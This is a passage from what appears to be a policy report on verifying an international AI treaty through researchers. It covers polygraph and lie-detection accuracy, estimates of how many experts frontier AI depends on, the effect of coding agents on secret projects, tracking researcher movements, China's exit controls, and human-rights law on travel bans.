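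Asking the same person again reveals even less by itself. The meta-analysis found strong evidence that liars are as consistent as truth-tellers from one interview to the next. Individual experiments can differ, and *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* found that consistent answers across two interviews were a sign of truth and evasive answers a sign of lying. But the meta-analysis suggests that UNSCOM's repeated interviews with the same Iraqi witnesses worked mainly because it had obtained new documents in between.

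### The polygraph and the ten spies

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions. Fear of being caught can change these reactions, but so can an innocent person's fear of being disbelieved. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) estimated the test's accuracy from 57 studies, mostly of mock crimes. It concluded that a polygraph can distinguish lies from truth much better than chance, but far from perfectly, when the test concerns a specific incident and the person has no training in how to beat it.

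Screening is harder because the examiner has no particular incident to ask about and very few of the people tested are guilty. The committee imagined testing 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, with an accuracy index of 0.90, which it considered better than real polygraphs could achieve. An index of 0.90 means that if one spy and one loyal employee took the test, the spy would have the more suspicious result nine times out of ten.

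The agency still has to decide how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure. The committee worked out the results for two thresholds:

| Result | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the low threshold the test catches 80 per cent of the spies and wrongly fails 16 per cent of the loyal employees. But 16 per cent of 9,990 is 1,598 people, so only 8 of the 1,606 who fail are spies, or about one in 200. The general formula is

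P(spy | fail) = *bs* / [*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*],

where *b* is the base rate (the share of spies among those tested), *s* is the share of spies who fail and *f* is the share of loyal employees who fail. Here that gives 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), or 0.5 per cent. If half the people tested were guilty, as might be true of suspects in a criminal case, the same test would be right about 83 per cent of those who failed.

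Raising the threshold spares most loyal employees but lets eight of the ten spies pass. Passing then barely lowers the chance that an employee is a spy, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. The committee found that many security officials nevertheless treated a pass as clearing someone of suspicion. It thought that Robert Hanssen, who spied inside the FBI for years, might well have kept passing tests like the ones the bureau introduced after his arrest.

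Inspecting a state differs from looking for spies because many of the state's experts may be lying if it has a secret project, and all of them are telling the truth if it has none. Inspectors could therefore look at how many people fail instead of which ones. If they test 100 honest experts with the low threshold, about 16 should fail. If 20 of the 100 are hiding a project, about 29 should fail, which would be very unlikely if everyone were honest.

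But this works only if inspectors know how often honest experts in that country fail. If fear of their own government raised that rate from 16 to 29 per cent, a country with no secrets would produce the same result. The committee found some evidence that truthful people may react like liars when they belong to a stigmatised group or know that the examiner thinks they are guilty. It also warned that people can deliberately alter all the reactions a polygraph measures, and a government could train its scientists to do so.

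Congress had told the US Energy Department to take the committee's findings into account when it revised its polygraph programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding the screening to abolishing it.

### Brain activity and recognition

Parkhouse and Ormerod cite brain-scanning studies in which lying coincided with greater activity in the prefrontal cortex, an area often linked to mental effort. But an honest witness trying to remember a conversation from four years ago also makes a mental effort, so such activity isn't a reliable sign of lying. In 2003 the National Research Council considered brain measurements promising but found no alternative that had outperformed the polygraph.

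Another approach, the concealed information test, checks whether a person recognises something. The examiner shows a series of words or pictures, only one of which would mean anything to someone involved, and measures whether the person reacts to it differently. Researchers were still refining the method in 2026. *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements*, for example, tracked eye movements and blinks.

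The National Research Council suggested that such tests might identify Al Qaeda members among detainees by using features of training camps that few other people would know. Inspectors could similarly show a physicist photographs of five workshops, one of them a suspected secret site. They would need a genuine photograph of the site that innocent physicists had never seen. The test could fail if the state showed the photograph to all its scientists or if the inspectorate published its evidence.

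### Lie detection by AI

AI systems judge some kinds of statements much better than others. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes earlier results that were only slightly above chance for hotel reviews and for people's opinions about friends, but reached nearly 80 per cent for real trials. The trials resemble inspections more closely because the speakers had a lot at stake. But establishing who lied is harder in a real trial than in an experiment, and a system might learn to recognise the kind of person courts convict.

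Another difficulty is that the signs of lying vary between individuals and cultures, according to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), which compares language models on three datasets. A system trained on American trials could misjudge an Iranian engineer. In October 2026, *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) still reported a limit on the accuracy of automated systems.

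More capable models may not detect lies much better from transcripts alone. If a rehearsed lie and a true account contain the same words, no model can tell them apart from the text. AI could probably help inspectors more by comparing testimony with thousands of invoices, log books and earlier interviews, since in experiments contradictions with the evidence are the best sign of lying.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list interviews with staff as one of six possible ways to verify rules on large AI projects. They think better lie detection might make interviews more revealing, but warn that the technology could be abused. A government could use a reliable lie detector to find whistleblowers, for example.

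### From students to state scientists

Most liars in these experiments are students with little to lose. Parkhouse and Ormerod promised their liars an extra £5 for convincing the interviewer. Preparation is also usually brief. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* (Cash, Dianiska and Lane, 2019) studied practised lies, which the speakers had told either once or three times. A state, by contrast, can rehearse its experts for months and correct the story after every interview.

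A state's cover story may also be mostly true, whereas students in experiments often have to invent a whole event. The staff at Al Hakam, the Iraqi plant that supposedly made animal feed, could have drawn its layout accurately and agreed about who worked where, because their lie was about the plant's purpose. Unexpected questions about rooms and dates would not have exposed the lie, but questions about why an animal-feed plant needed a particular piece of equipment might have.

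Interpreters add further problems. A witness who understands the interviewer's language gains time to think while the interpreter translates a surprise question. The translation may also lose hesitations, small details and word choices that analysts would want to examine. Asking the witness for a drawing avoids some of these problems.

Higher stakes could make lying easier to detect. DePaulo and colleagues found that cues to deception were stronger when people were more motivated to succeed, especially when their self-image depended on it. But a scientist who believes that a lie told under orders isn't a lie may feel little shame, and an honest colleague may be just as tense as a liar.

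Inspectors also have advantages that interviewers in experiments usually lack. They may know the science, have years of files and be able to spend four hours on a single subject. Parkhouse and Ormerod's interviewers had to follow a fixed list of questions and had no documents. The experiments are therefore good evidence that an inspector can learn little from a witness's manner, but they may underestimate what a specialist can learn from technical answers.

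### Weak signals as prompts for inquiry

Scher suggests using polygraphs and other lie detection to screen AI researchers and officials who might know of secret projects, and argues that even unreliable signals could prompt further investigation. The National Research Council accepted a similar use of the polygraph, saying that if agencies screened employees at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason for detailed investigation and never as grounds for punishment.

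The usefulness of such a prompt depends on its accuracy. Suppose that 5 of 100 researchers are hiding banned work. An inspector with average unaided judgement would suspect about 39 of them, of whom only two would be guilty. Suspicion would raise the chance of guilt from 5 to about 6 per cent, which is little better than choosing people at random. With the low threshold, the test in the spy example would produce a useful shortlist of about 19 people, four of them guilty, but real polygraphs are probably less accurate.

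In a larger group with fewer violators, following up on leads would take most of the effort. If ten researchers out of 10,000 were hiding something, the same test would produce 1,606 leads. Checking them at one week each would take one investigator about 31 years. It would make more sense to narrow the group first, using purchase records or unexplained job changes, and test only the people who remained.

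Scher's proposal also requires a follow-up that is more accurate than the original signal. The National Research Council knew of no better test to give employees who failed the polygraph, which left only slow investigations. Inspectors can sometimes visit a building or examine its records, so weak signals may be more useful to them than to employers. But the inspected state might refuse access if a witness's nervousness were the only reason for the visit.

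A polygraph may deter violations or prompt confessions simply because people believe it works. Someone hiding a private crime has reason to fear the test. But a scientist working on a secret project under government orders may have more to fear from confessing, and the government can tell him how often guilty people pass.

A contradiction is usually a better lead than a failed polygraph because it shows inspectors what to check. If an engineer denies ordering a furnace but his signature is on the invoice, inspectors can trace the delivery. From a failed test, they learn only that he reacted to a question. If he passes, they should be just as willing to trace the furnace as before.

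## How many people frontier AI development depends on

Interviewing or tracking AI researchers is practical only if frontier AI development depends on a few people who are hard to replace. Suppose a state has 20 researchers on a secret project, and inspectors interview 500 people picked at random from everyone with the right skills. If 5,000 people have those skills, the inspectors have about an 88 per cent chance of interviewing at least one of the 20, though any of the 20 may lie. If 50,000 people have them, the chance falls to about 18 per cent.

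Published estimates of the number of people run from fewer than 150 to tens of millions, mainly because they count different things.

### Where the numbers come from

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty on superintelligence, estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They started with the 2,708 people whom developers credited on six models: 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, and 199, 177 and 168 for the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. They nearly doubled this total because Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough detail to count their staff, and other companies may have strong teams too.

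Credits are a rough guide to headcount. Each company decides whom to include, and someone who changed employers between two models may appear twice. The three Chinese lists have 544 names in total, fewer than half as many as Gemini's. The Chinese teams may have been smaller, or they may have credited a smaller share of the people involved. The lists also date from 2025 or earlier and would omit staff whose employers keep their work secret.

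Scher and colleagues also report a common belief that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. The only support they cite is David Luan's answer of "sub-150" when Heath asked him, in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race* (August 2025), how many people could plan and build a frontier model from start to finish. Luan added that perhaps another 500 would be extremely valuable if they worked alongside enough of the 150, and he thought the total was probably under 1,000.

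Luan was well placed to guess because he had led the teams behind GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and then a large language model project at Google. But he made the guess in conversation, without working from a list. He had spent those years at American companies and may have overlooked people in China. He also stood to benefit from the idea that such experts are rare, since Amazon had recently hired him and most of his start-up's technical team.

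The larger estimates count people less closely connected to frontier work. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000 without explaining the figure. They estimate that the main AI hardware companies employ about a million people, but this includes everyone at Samsung and Huawei, and they think the crucial researchers may number only a few thousand. Their estimate of tens of millions draws on figures such as the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the 4.8 million people who have taken a popular online machine learning course, but very few of these people could improve a leading model.

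Scher reviewed the same range in 2026 and considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. An inspectorate conducting ten interviews every working day would take about two years to interview 5,000 people, 20 years for 50,000 and 4,000 years for 10 million. It could therefore interview the staff of the leading companies, but would have to select whom to interview from any larger group.

### Who can do what, and who would know

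A single total combines people with very different abilities, and it leaves out many who could expose a secret project.

| Group | Rough size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Can lead a frontier project | Fewer than 150 | Luan's guess (Heath) |
| Can contribute to one | From about 500 to 5,000 | Luan's guess (Heath); model credits (Scher and colleagues) |
| Can reproduce published methods | Perhaps tens of thousands | No direct count; conference attendance gives a rough idea |
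| Would know that a secret project exists | From a handful to hundreds | No count; depends on the project |

The project leaders are the easiest to list, but a government would need only a few of them. Luan also expects the best teams to stay small, and he would rather have ten of the best people than a hundred average ones. Software engineers can divide a word processor into parts and work on them separately, but every decision in training a model affects all the others because the result is a single model.

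A project whose staff can only reproduce published methods would normally be behind the frontier. This would matter less under a treaty that stopped everyone else, because a government with enough chips could apply known methods on a larger scale and overtake the states that were complying.

People who are not AI experts may also know about a secret project, because someone has to buy the chips, approve the budget, connect the power and guard the building. Scher suggests interviewing relevant officials as well as researchers, but counts of AI experts do not include officials or electricians.

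Some of the experts might know nothing useful, though, because secret programmes divide their work. An engineer who speeds up a piece of code may believe it is for a permitted product.

### Staff turnover and new experts

AI researchers change jobs often. Luan left Amazon in February 2026, and the company later closed the lab he had run, according to The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab*. The Verge's *Money no longer matters to AI’s top talent* cites earlier reports of a "mass exodus" from xAI. Fortune (2026) reported in January that staff were leaving the start-up Thinking Machines for OpenAI, where some had worked before. A former researcher spoke of "insane packages" to bring them back.

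Companies probably wouldn't pay researchers so much if they could easily replace them. But companies have kept producing better models while losing well-known researchers, so not many individuals can be indispensable. When researchers move between companies, the total number of experts stays the same, but each company's methods spread to its rivals.

Fortune suggests the moves may also have happened because new companies lack the vast computing clusters of established ones. If so, leading experts are much less productive without a large cluster, and a government that secretly recruited them would also have to hide many chips.

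Turnover also makes career moves harder to interpret. A sudden resignation might be worth investigating in a field where people rarely change jobs, but where whole teams leave within weeks, it may mean only that a competitor offered more money.

New experts also appear quickly. Luan said that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier, and that newcomers from physics or quantitative finance soon make a big difference. Suppose 150 leaders each trained one other person to the same level every four years, the newcomers then did the same, and nobody left the field. There would be 300 leaders after four years and 600 after eight. A list of names made when the treaty took effect would by then cover only a quarter of them.

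A treaty would probably slow this growth. Luan wants newcomers to work beside people who have learned the lessons of earlier training attempts, and if large training runs stopped, nobody would learn new lessons from them. The draft treaty also bans teaching prohibited research. Fewer people might therefore have recent experience of leading a large project, even though at least as many people could follow published papers.

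Open-weight models make the original experts less important. The developers of these models release the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable computers can run or modify a model without the people who built it. Some developers also publish their methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because their developers had described the training in detail. It catalogues 17 innovations for DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek developed five and took the other 12 from outside.

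Secrecy would preserve some of the leading groups' advantage. Scher estimates that if these groups don't publish or leak their methods, outsiders can learn only what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. That lead is short compared with the decades a treaty might have to last.

### Advances that needed few chips

Researchers outside the leading companies could matter even more if important ideas need little equipment. Barnett, who also helped write the draft treaty, investigated how much computing power past ideas had needed. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total number of calculations in its experiments and the capacity of the hardware.

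About half of the innovations would have been possible on no more than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. About half would also have been possible under a cap on total calculations set at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was among those that took the least computation to develop. Its inventors used a single machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

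Eight H100 chips would have cost about $250,000 in 2025, at the prices Scher and colleagues give. Their draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight. If a few people with such a cluster can make an important advance, inspectors who interview only the staff of leading companies will miss those people.

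Barnett's figures probably understate the resources the research required. They leave out failed experiments that were never published, and often the later work that tested an idea on larger models. They also leave out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything done after pretraining. Scher adds that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and that the benefits of several of the most important advances depend on scale. A small group might therefore find a promising idea but be unable to tell whether it works at scale.

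The hardware needed for the innovations Barnett studied also roughly doubled each year. If that trend continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide. But researchers limited to fewer chips would probably find ways to experiment with less compute, so his caps might have blocked less than half of the innovations.

Barnett's findings weaken the claim that only a few hundred people matter, at least for discovering new methods. They weaken it much less for building a frontier model, which still takes thousands of chips and people who know how to use them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might pursue a completely different approach to AI. These researchers would be harder to find, because neither a list of well-known experts nor a register of large data centres would help much.

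A ban would discourage many people from attempting frontier AI research. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. If the same range applied to 5,000 company staff, the remaining effort would equal that of 50 to 500 people. That could still be enough for a serious project if one government employed most of them.

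### How automation shrinks a secret project

AI systems now do part of the research themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines the company's use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks the agents completed without human help rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

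People still have to choose the tasks, judge the results and deal with the failures, so these rates don't mean that OpenAI could do without 46 per cent of its researchers. Even if agents took over 46 per cent of all the work and nobody had to check it, a team of 100 would need 54 people. Agents would have to do 90 per cent of the work before the team could shrink to ten. OpenAI itself says that humans are "still central to AI development" (reported in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

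The agents' abilities are also uneven. OpenAI estimated their success at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. A secret project might need less of that code than a company with millions of customers, although it would still have to run its own agents efficiently. Any secret project would need to monitor long training runs, and automating that work would remove people who could see that a large model was being built.

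When AI agents replace staff, fewer people need to know about the project. In the example at the start of this section, inspectors interviewed 500 of 5,000 experts and had an 88 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the 20 insiders. With two insiders, the chance would be 19 per cent. Whistleblowing would also become less likely, because fewer people could come forward and a government can vet two people for loyalty more carefully than 20.

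Agents need computing power. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of it a day, or more than $8 million a year if they did so every day. A secret project that replaced people with agents would therefore have fewer potential witnesses but more chips to hide. It would need fewer chips as the cost of running agents fell.

Scher thinks AI systems will probably do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. These systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, but monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Inspectors could use software to check agents' activity on declared chips for signs of banned research, but this would not cover chips they had not found.

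Verification based on researchers would no longer be reliable once a government had both the weights of a model that could do the research without experts and enough unmonitored chips to run it. Scher concludes that most AI research needs both human experts and computing power until models become capable enough, and only computing power after that. Interviews would still show what researchers had done before then, but if they reported no later work, that would be weak evidence that the research had stopped.

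Scher and colleagues designed their treaty to stop development before this point. They wrote that in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. OpenAI's figures from 14 months later make that assumption harder to rely on. If a capable model's weights were already widely available when a treaty began, banning further training would not restore the need for human experts.

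It may be hard to tell when a secret project has stopped needing human researchers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and found that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A government might also have a secret model that was better than any public one. Inspectors could therefore go on interviewing researchers for some time after the project had stopped needing them.

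Even a fully automated project would need people to order it, pay for it and supply its electricity. Inspectors would have to look for witnesses among officials, chip buyers and data-centre staff, most of whom would not be on a list of AI researchers.

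## Tracking and restricting the movement of AI researchers

Inspectors learn more from tracking groups of researchers than from tracking individuals. If several specialists in one subject stop publishing at about the same time, leave an employer together or turn up at the same institute, they may have joined a secret project. Governments also watch their own experts, and China now makes some AI researchers ask permission before travelling abroad.

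### The missing fission papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov drew the best-known inference of this kind in 1942. Two years earlier, according to Time magazine, he and a colleague named Petrzhak had run an experiment deep in the Moscow subway that first proved that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. He was a Red Army lieutenant when he got hold of some recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared, and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one as well. In 1943, with intelligence reports confirming the Western project, the authorities recalled him from the front.

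He could have learned very little from a gap in one person's publications. Suppose a researcher publishes two papers a year on average, at random times. The chance of publishing none in a given year is e⁻², or about 14 per cent, so among 5,000 such researchers, nearly 700 would publish nothing that year by chance. But the chance that ten particular researchers would all publish nothing by coincidence is e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion, so when papers on a whole subject stop appearing, there is almost certainly a common cause.

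A halt in publication need not be caused by a weapons project. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, reports that American physicists began trying to stop publication in the spring of 1939. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused to take part, and papers kept appearing freely for about another year. In April 1940 Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals published, mainly because of uranium fission. The United States had still not decided to build a bomb in late 1940, so if Flyorov had noticed missing papers then, they would have shown only that American physicists were worried about one.

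Even in 1942, he couldn't learn from the journals where the work was going on or how far it had got. People also remember his inference because it was right, and nobody has counted the scientists who suspected something sinister from a gap in publication that meant nothing.

### Following DeepSeek's authors

AI researchers leave more traces than wartime physicists did. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that includes authors' employers and universities, to look up the 223 people credited on five papers by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Of the 201 people whose affiliations they found, 111 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been affiliated with an American one at some point, most for a single year. Thirty-one people had contributed to all five papers,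 so an inspectorate looking for a core team could start with them.

The records place only 171 of the 201 authors in China in 2025. They put 15 in the United States, at places including Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, and another 15 in other countries. A few of these 30 may have been visitors to DeepSeek or have recently left it. But catalogues can easily merge people who share a name, and one of the authors appears as "B. Zhang", with ties to the University of Southern California from 2007 to 2022. If all 30 were working in China, the records had the wrong country for 15 per cent of the group. The true error rate could be higher, because this check would miss anyone the records put at the wrong Chinese institution.

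Author lists are also incomplete. DeepSeek's first paper named 53 people in supporting teams without listing them as authors, and 40 of them became authors on later papers. Lists also include people who did not work on research and engineering, who made up 49 of the 197 authors on the DeepSeek-V3 paper. Most of these 49 had labelled data or dealt with business and compliance. Lists go out of date quickly too. Two more major papers brought the total number of authors to 356 by April 2026, so a list made a year earlier would have lacked at least 133 of them.

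Career databases, conference programmes and job advertisements can fill some of the gaps, but there seem to be no published error rates for finding secret research this way. Career databases depend largely on what people post about themselves. Conference programmes name the speakers but not most of the audience, and a researcher may miss a conference because of the cost or a visa problem. A job advertisement can reveal a project before it has staff, for example if an obscure institute wants engineers who have trained models on thousands of chips. A secret project could recruit by private invitation instead.

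DeepSeek was also an easy case because the company named its researchers in its papers, which a government hiding a project would not do.

### China's travel approvals

Chinese authorities have long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. Staff at private AI companies had more freedom, although some had to report their trips. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, controls on these staff began at DeepSeek, and top researchers at other private companies have since had to hand their passports to their employers.

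Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, published on 26 May 2026, reports that founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now also need official approval before they go abroad. Government agencies choose them for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, who could not say how many people the rule would cover.

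### The sale of Manus

The Chinese government was also trying to undo the sale of an AI company whose staff had already left China. Manus, which makes an AI agent that runs on other companies' models, closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and moved to Singapore. Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, explains that the move let Manus get around both American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies and Chinese rules on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. That December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus. Fortune (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, puts the price at more than $2 billion.

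In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. On 27 April the agency ordered the companies to reverse Meta's acquisition of Manus. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) says this was the first time China had used its security rules on foreign investment to undo a completed deal. Meta had already integrated Manus's operations, and reversing the deal can't remove the knowledge Meta's engineers gained from Manus's staff.

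The founders' case matters for inspections because they were already living abroad. An inspectorate could have interviewed them in Singapore in February but not in April.

### The September rules and families

China tightened its written rules that summer. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* reports that investment rules that took effect on 1 July restrict companies from "dispatching technical personnel across borders". On 31 July the government announced a regulation on leaving and entering the country, and it took effect on 15 September.

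Under Article 4 of the regulation issued by China's cabinet, the State Council (2026), ministries can forbid citizens to leave the country if they break rules on export control or the technology trade in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The article sets no maximum period for such a ban, whereas its bans on other grounds last from six months to three years. Article 6 normally requires the authorities to give the person written reasons, but not if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher might first learn of a ban at the airport.

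*China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) says the rules specifically target people who work on batteries, rare earths and AI, but Article 4 doesn't name any industry. The Chinese lawyers Song and Guan (2026) read Article 4 narrowly. They say that a ban requires a violation, that nobody can be kept in China because of an occupation or employer alone, and that the regulation creates no new system of exit approvals. If they are right, the approvals that Bloomberg described in May must rest on other rules or on informal pressure. But Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that outsiders will learn how far the powers extend only when the authorities use them (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

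On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the controls now covered the spouses and children of certain executives in AI and chipmaking. These relatives need permission to go abroad, even for a short trip, according to InternetUA's summary of the report, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Two sources said agencies had already informed several specialists. The rule is not a complete ban, and it is unclear whether it applies to the family of everyone on the list. The government had not publicly confirmed it by 1 October, according to 吳's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (2026).

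### American controls

The United States once restricted its own scientists' travel as well. According to a summary by the Scholars Strategy Network, Mario Daniels's *Controlling Knowledge, Controlling People* (2019) shows how the government used passport restrictions early in the Cold War to control scientists and the spread of their knowledge. Another of his studies examines how the government combined visa restrictions with export controls.

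Today the main American controls govern which foreigners may enter the country and what they may learn there, whereas China's restrict travel abroad by its own citizens. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign researcher inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. John Krige writes that officials have enforced such controls more strictly since the attacks of September 2001, and that the rule limits everyday sharing of knowledge even in unclassified research. An American AI researcher, by contrast, can normally fly to Vienna for an interview without asking the government.

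Export rules might still prevent the researcher from answering the questions. International inspectors are foreigners, so explaining a controlled technology to them could require an export licence. Chinese researchers could have the same problem. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether even a conversation could count as transferring controlled technology abroad. An AI agreement would need to exempt answers to inspectors from both countries' export rules, or a researcher who answered honestly could break the law.

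### How exit controls affect verification

To run its travel approvals, the Chinese government has to keep a list of the people it considers most important to AI. Comparing this list with the personnel declaration China gives inspectors would be a good test of whether the declaration was complete. A state may want to omit people on secret projects from its declaration, but it has a strong reason to include them on a list meant to stop leaks. The government would probably refuse to show the list to foreigners, and if an agreement obliged it to, it could prepare a second version that leaves them out.

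The controls also let the government decide which experts can meet inspectors abroad. The family rule gives it more leverage over witnesses, because officials can approve a scientist's trip but refuse their spouse's. In 2002, Iraq had formally agreed to let scientists leave, but no interviews took place abroad. An agreement could require states to automatically approve interview trips for witnesses and their families. The right to leave one's own country, which human rights law protects with exceptions, would support such a clause.

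A refusal to let someone travel would be weak evidence of a secret project, because China has an obvious innocent reason to keep its best researchers at home, which is to stop American companies from hiring them.

Exit controls also make ordinary movement tracking less informative. A leading Chinese researcher who missed several foreign conferences in a row might once have attracted attention, but may now be waiting for a permit. Bloomberg suggests that engineers with international ambitions may go abroad earlier in their careers. If they do, the Chinese researchers whom inspectors can most easily meet abroad will have left before they knew much.

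### Why innocent moves look suspicious

Almost any system for tracking AI researchers would have flagged Manus in the summer of 2025, when the celebrated Chinese AI company closed its offices and its core staff left the country together. They had commercial reasons for leaving, and within months Meta announced that it was buying the company.

Corporate secrecy produces the same signs as state secrecy. A professor who joins a leading AI company may publish nothing for years, because the company doesn't want to help its competitors. Founders of a new company may hide what they are working on until they have a product, and some employment contracts keep people from starting with a rival for months after they leave. Silence stood out in the journals Flyorov read because physicists normally published their results, but it would stand out less in frontier AI, where it is already common.

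Tracking researchers' job changes could produce many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading companies have 5,000 researchers, 15 per cent of them change jobs in a year, and one in ten of those who move leaves no public trace of the new work. Then 75 people would seem to have vanished. If a secret project recruited another 20, inspectors would have 95 names, and about one in five would be a real lead. This would be a better starting point than most lie detection could provide. But if there were no secret project, inspectors would still have 75 names to check. They couldn't tell from the total whether a project existed, because the total could easily rise or fall by 20 from one year to the next through ordinary turnover.

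Mistakes in the records would make this much harder. If the records gave the wrong country for 15 per cent of the 5,000, as they may have done for DeepSeek's authors, the error would affect 750 people. A researcher in Hangzhou could appear to have moved to Boston because someone with the same name published a paper there.

Inspectors could clear up many false alarms by asking the employer or the researcher, and they would have to ask less often if the treaty required job changes to be reported. They could also prioritize groups of missing researchers near large chip purchases or new power lines, because training frontier models takes many chips and a lot of power.

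Movement tracking would probably be least reliable in the first year of an AI agreement. A ban on frontier research would force thousands of people to change jobs at once, so a government could assemble a secret team without their moves standing out. It could also keep an existing team in the same offices, with the same employer and job titles, and change only what the team worked on.

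## Privacy, labour rights and compelled testimony

A democracy that signed an AI agreement would need a law setting out what researchers had to do, and its courts could strike down parts of that law, so it could not simply copy China's exit controls. Existing statutes and judgments suggest that the law could require researchers to testify under oath and disclose where they had worked. A travel ban or compulsory lie detector tests at private companies would be much harder to defend in court.

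### The right to leave

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own (Article 12). Governments may restrict this right only by law and only where necessary for certain purposes, such as national security. Protocol 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights has almost the same rule. But China has not ratified the Covenant, and the United States ratified it with a declaration that prevents people from relying on it directly in American courts. Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, has not ratified Protocol 4.

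In *General Comment No. 27* (1999), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said that a restriction must be the least intrusive way to achieve its purpose. The Committee added that a government can't keep people in the country merely because they hold state secrets.

The European Court of Human Rights has applied similar reasoning to Russian weapons staff. The applicant in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006) had worked for a state rocket agency and promised not to contact foreigners without permission. *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011) concerned a retired officer who had known secret details of rocket tests at the Baikonur launch site. Russia denied him a passport for about five years, arguing that he had signed a contract accepting the restriction and had received a 20 per cent pay rise for it.

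The Court ruled for both men. It reasoned that travel bans had made sense when the Soviet state also censored letters and prevented unsupervised contact with foreigners. By the time of these cases, people could pass secrets abroad without leaving the country.

Ten more applicants won their case at the European Court of Human Rights in *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018). Several had travelled abroad while they still had access to secrets, and Russia restricted their travel only after they left their jobs. One had visited his parents in Estonia more than ten times during his military service. After he left the military, Russia refused him a passport, and he missed his mother's funeral.

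A government could argue that a travel ban under an AI agreement served a different purpose by keeping experts from joining secret projects abroad. That would be a stronger justification, but a researcher can also help a foreign project remotely. A duty to report trips would be easier to defend, though the UN Human Rights Committee counts having to give an exact travel route among the obstacles to leaving a country.

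American law leaves more to Congress. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court recognised travel as part of the liberty the Constitution protects and held that Congress had not authorised the State Department to refuse passports to suspected communists. On the same day, it ruled for Weldon Dayton, a physicist who wanted to take a research job in India.

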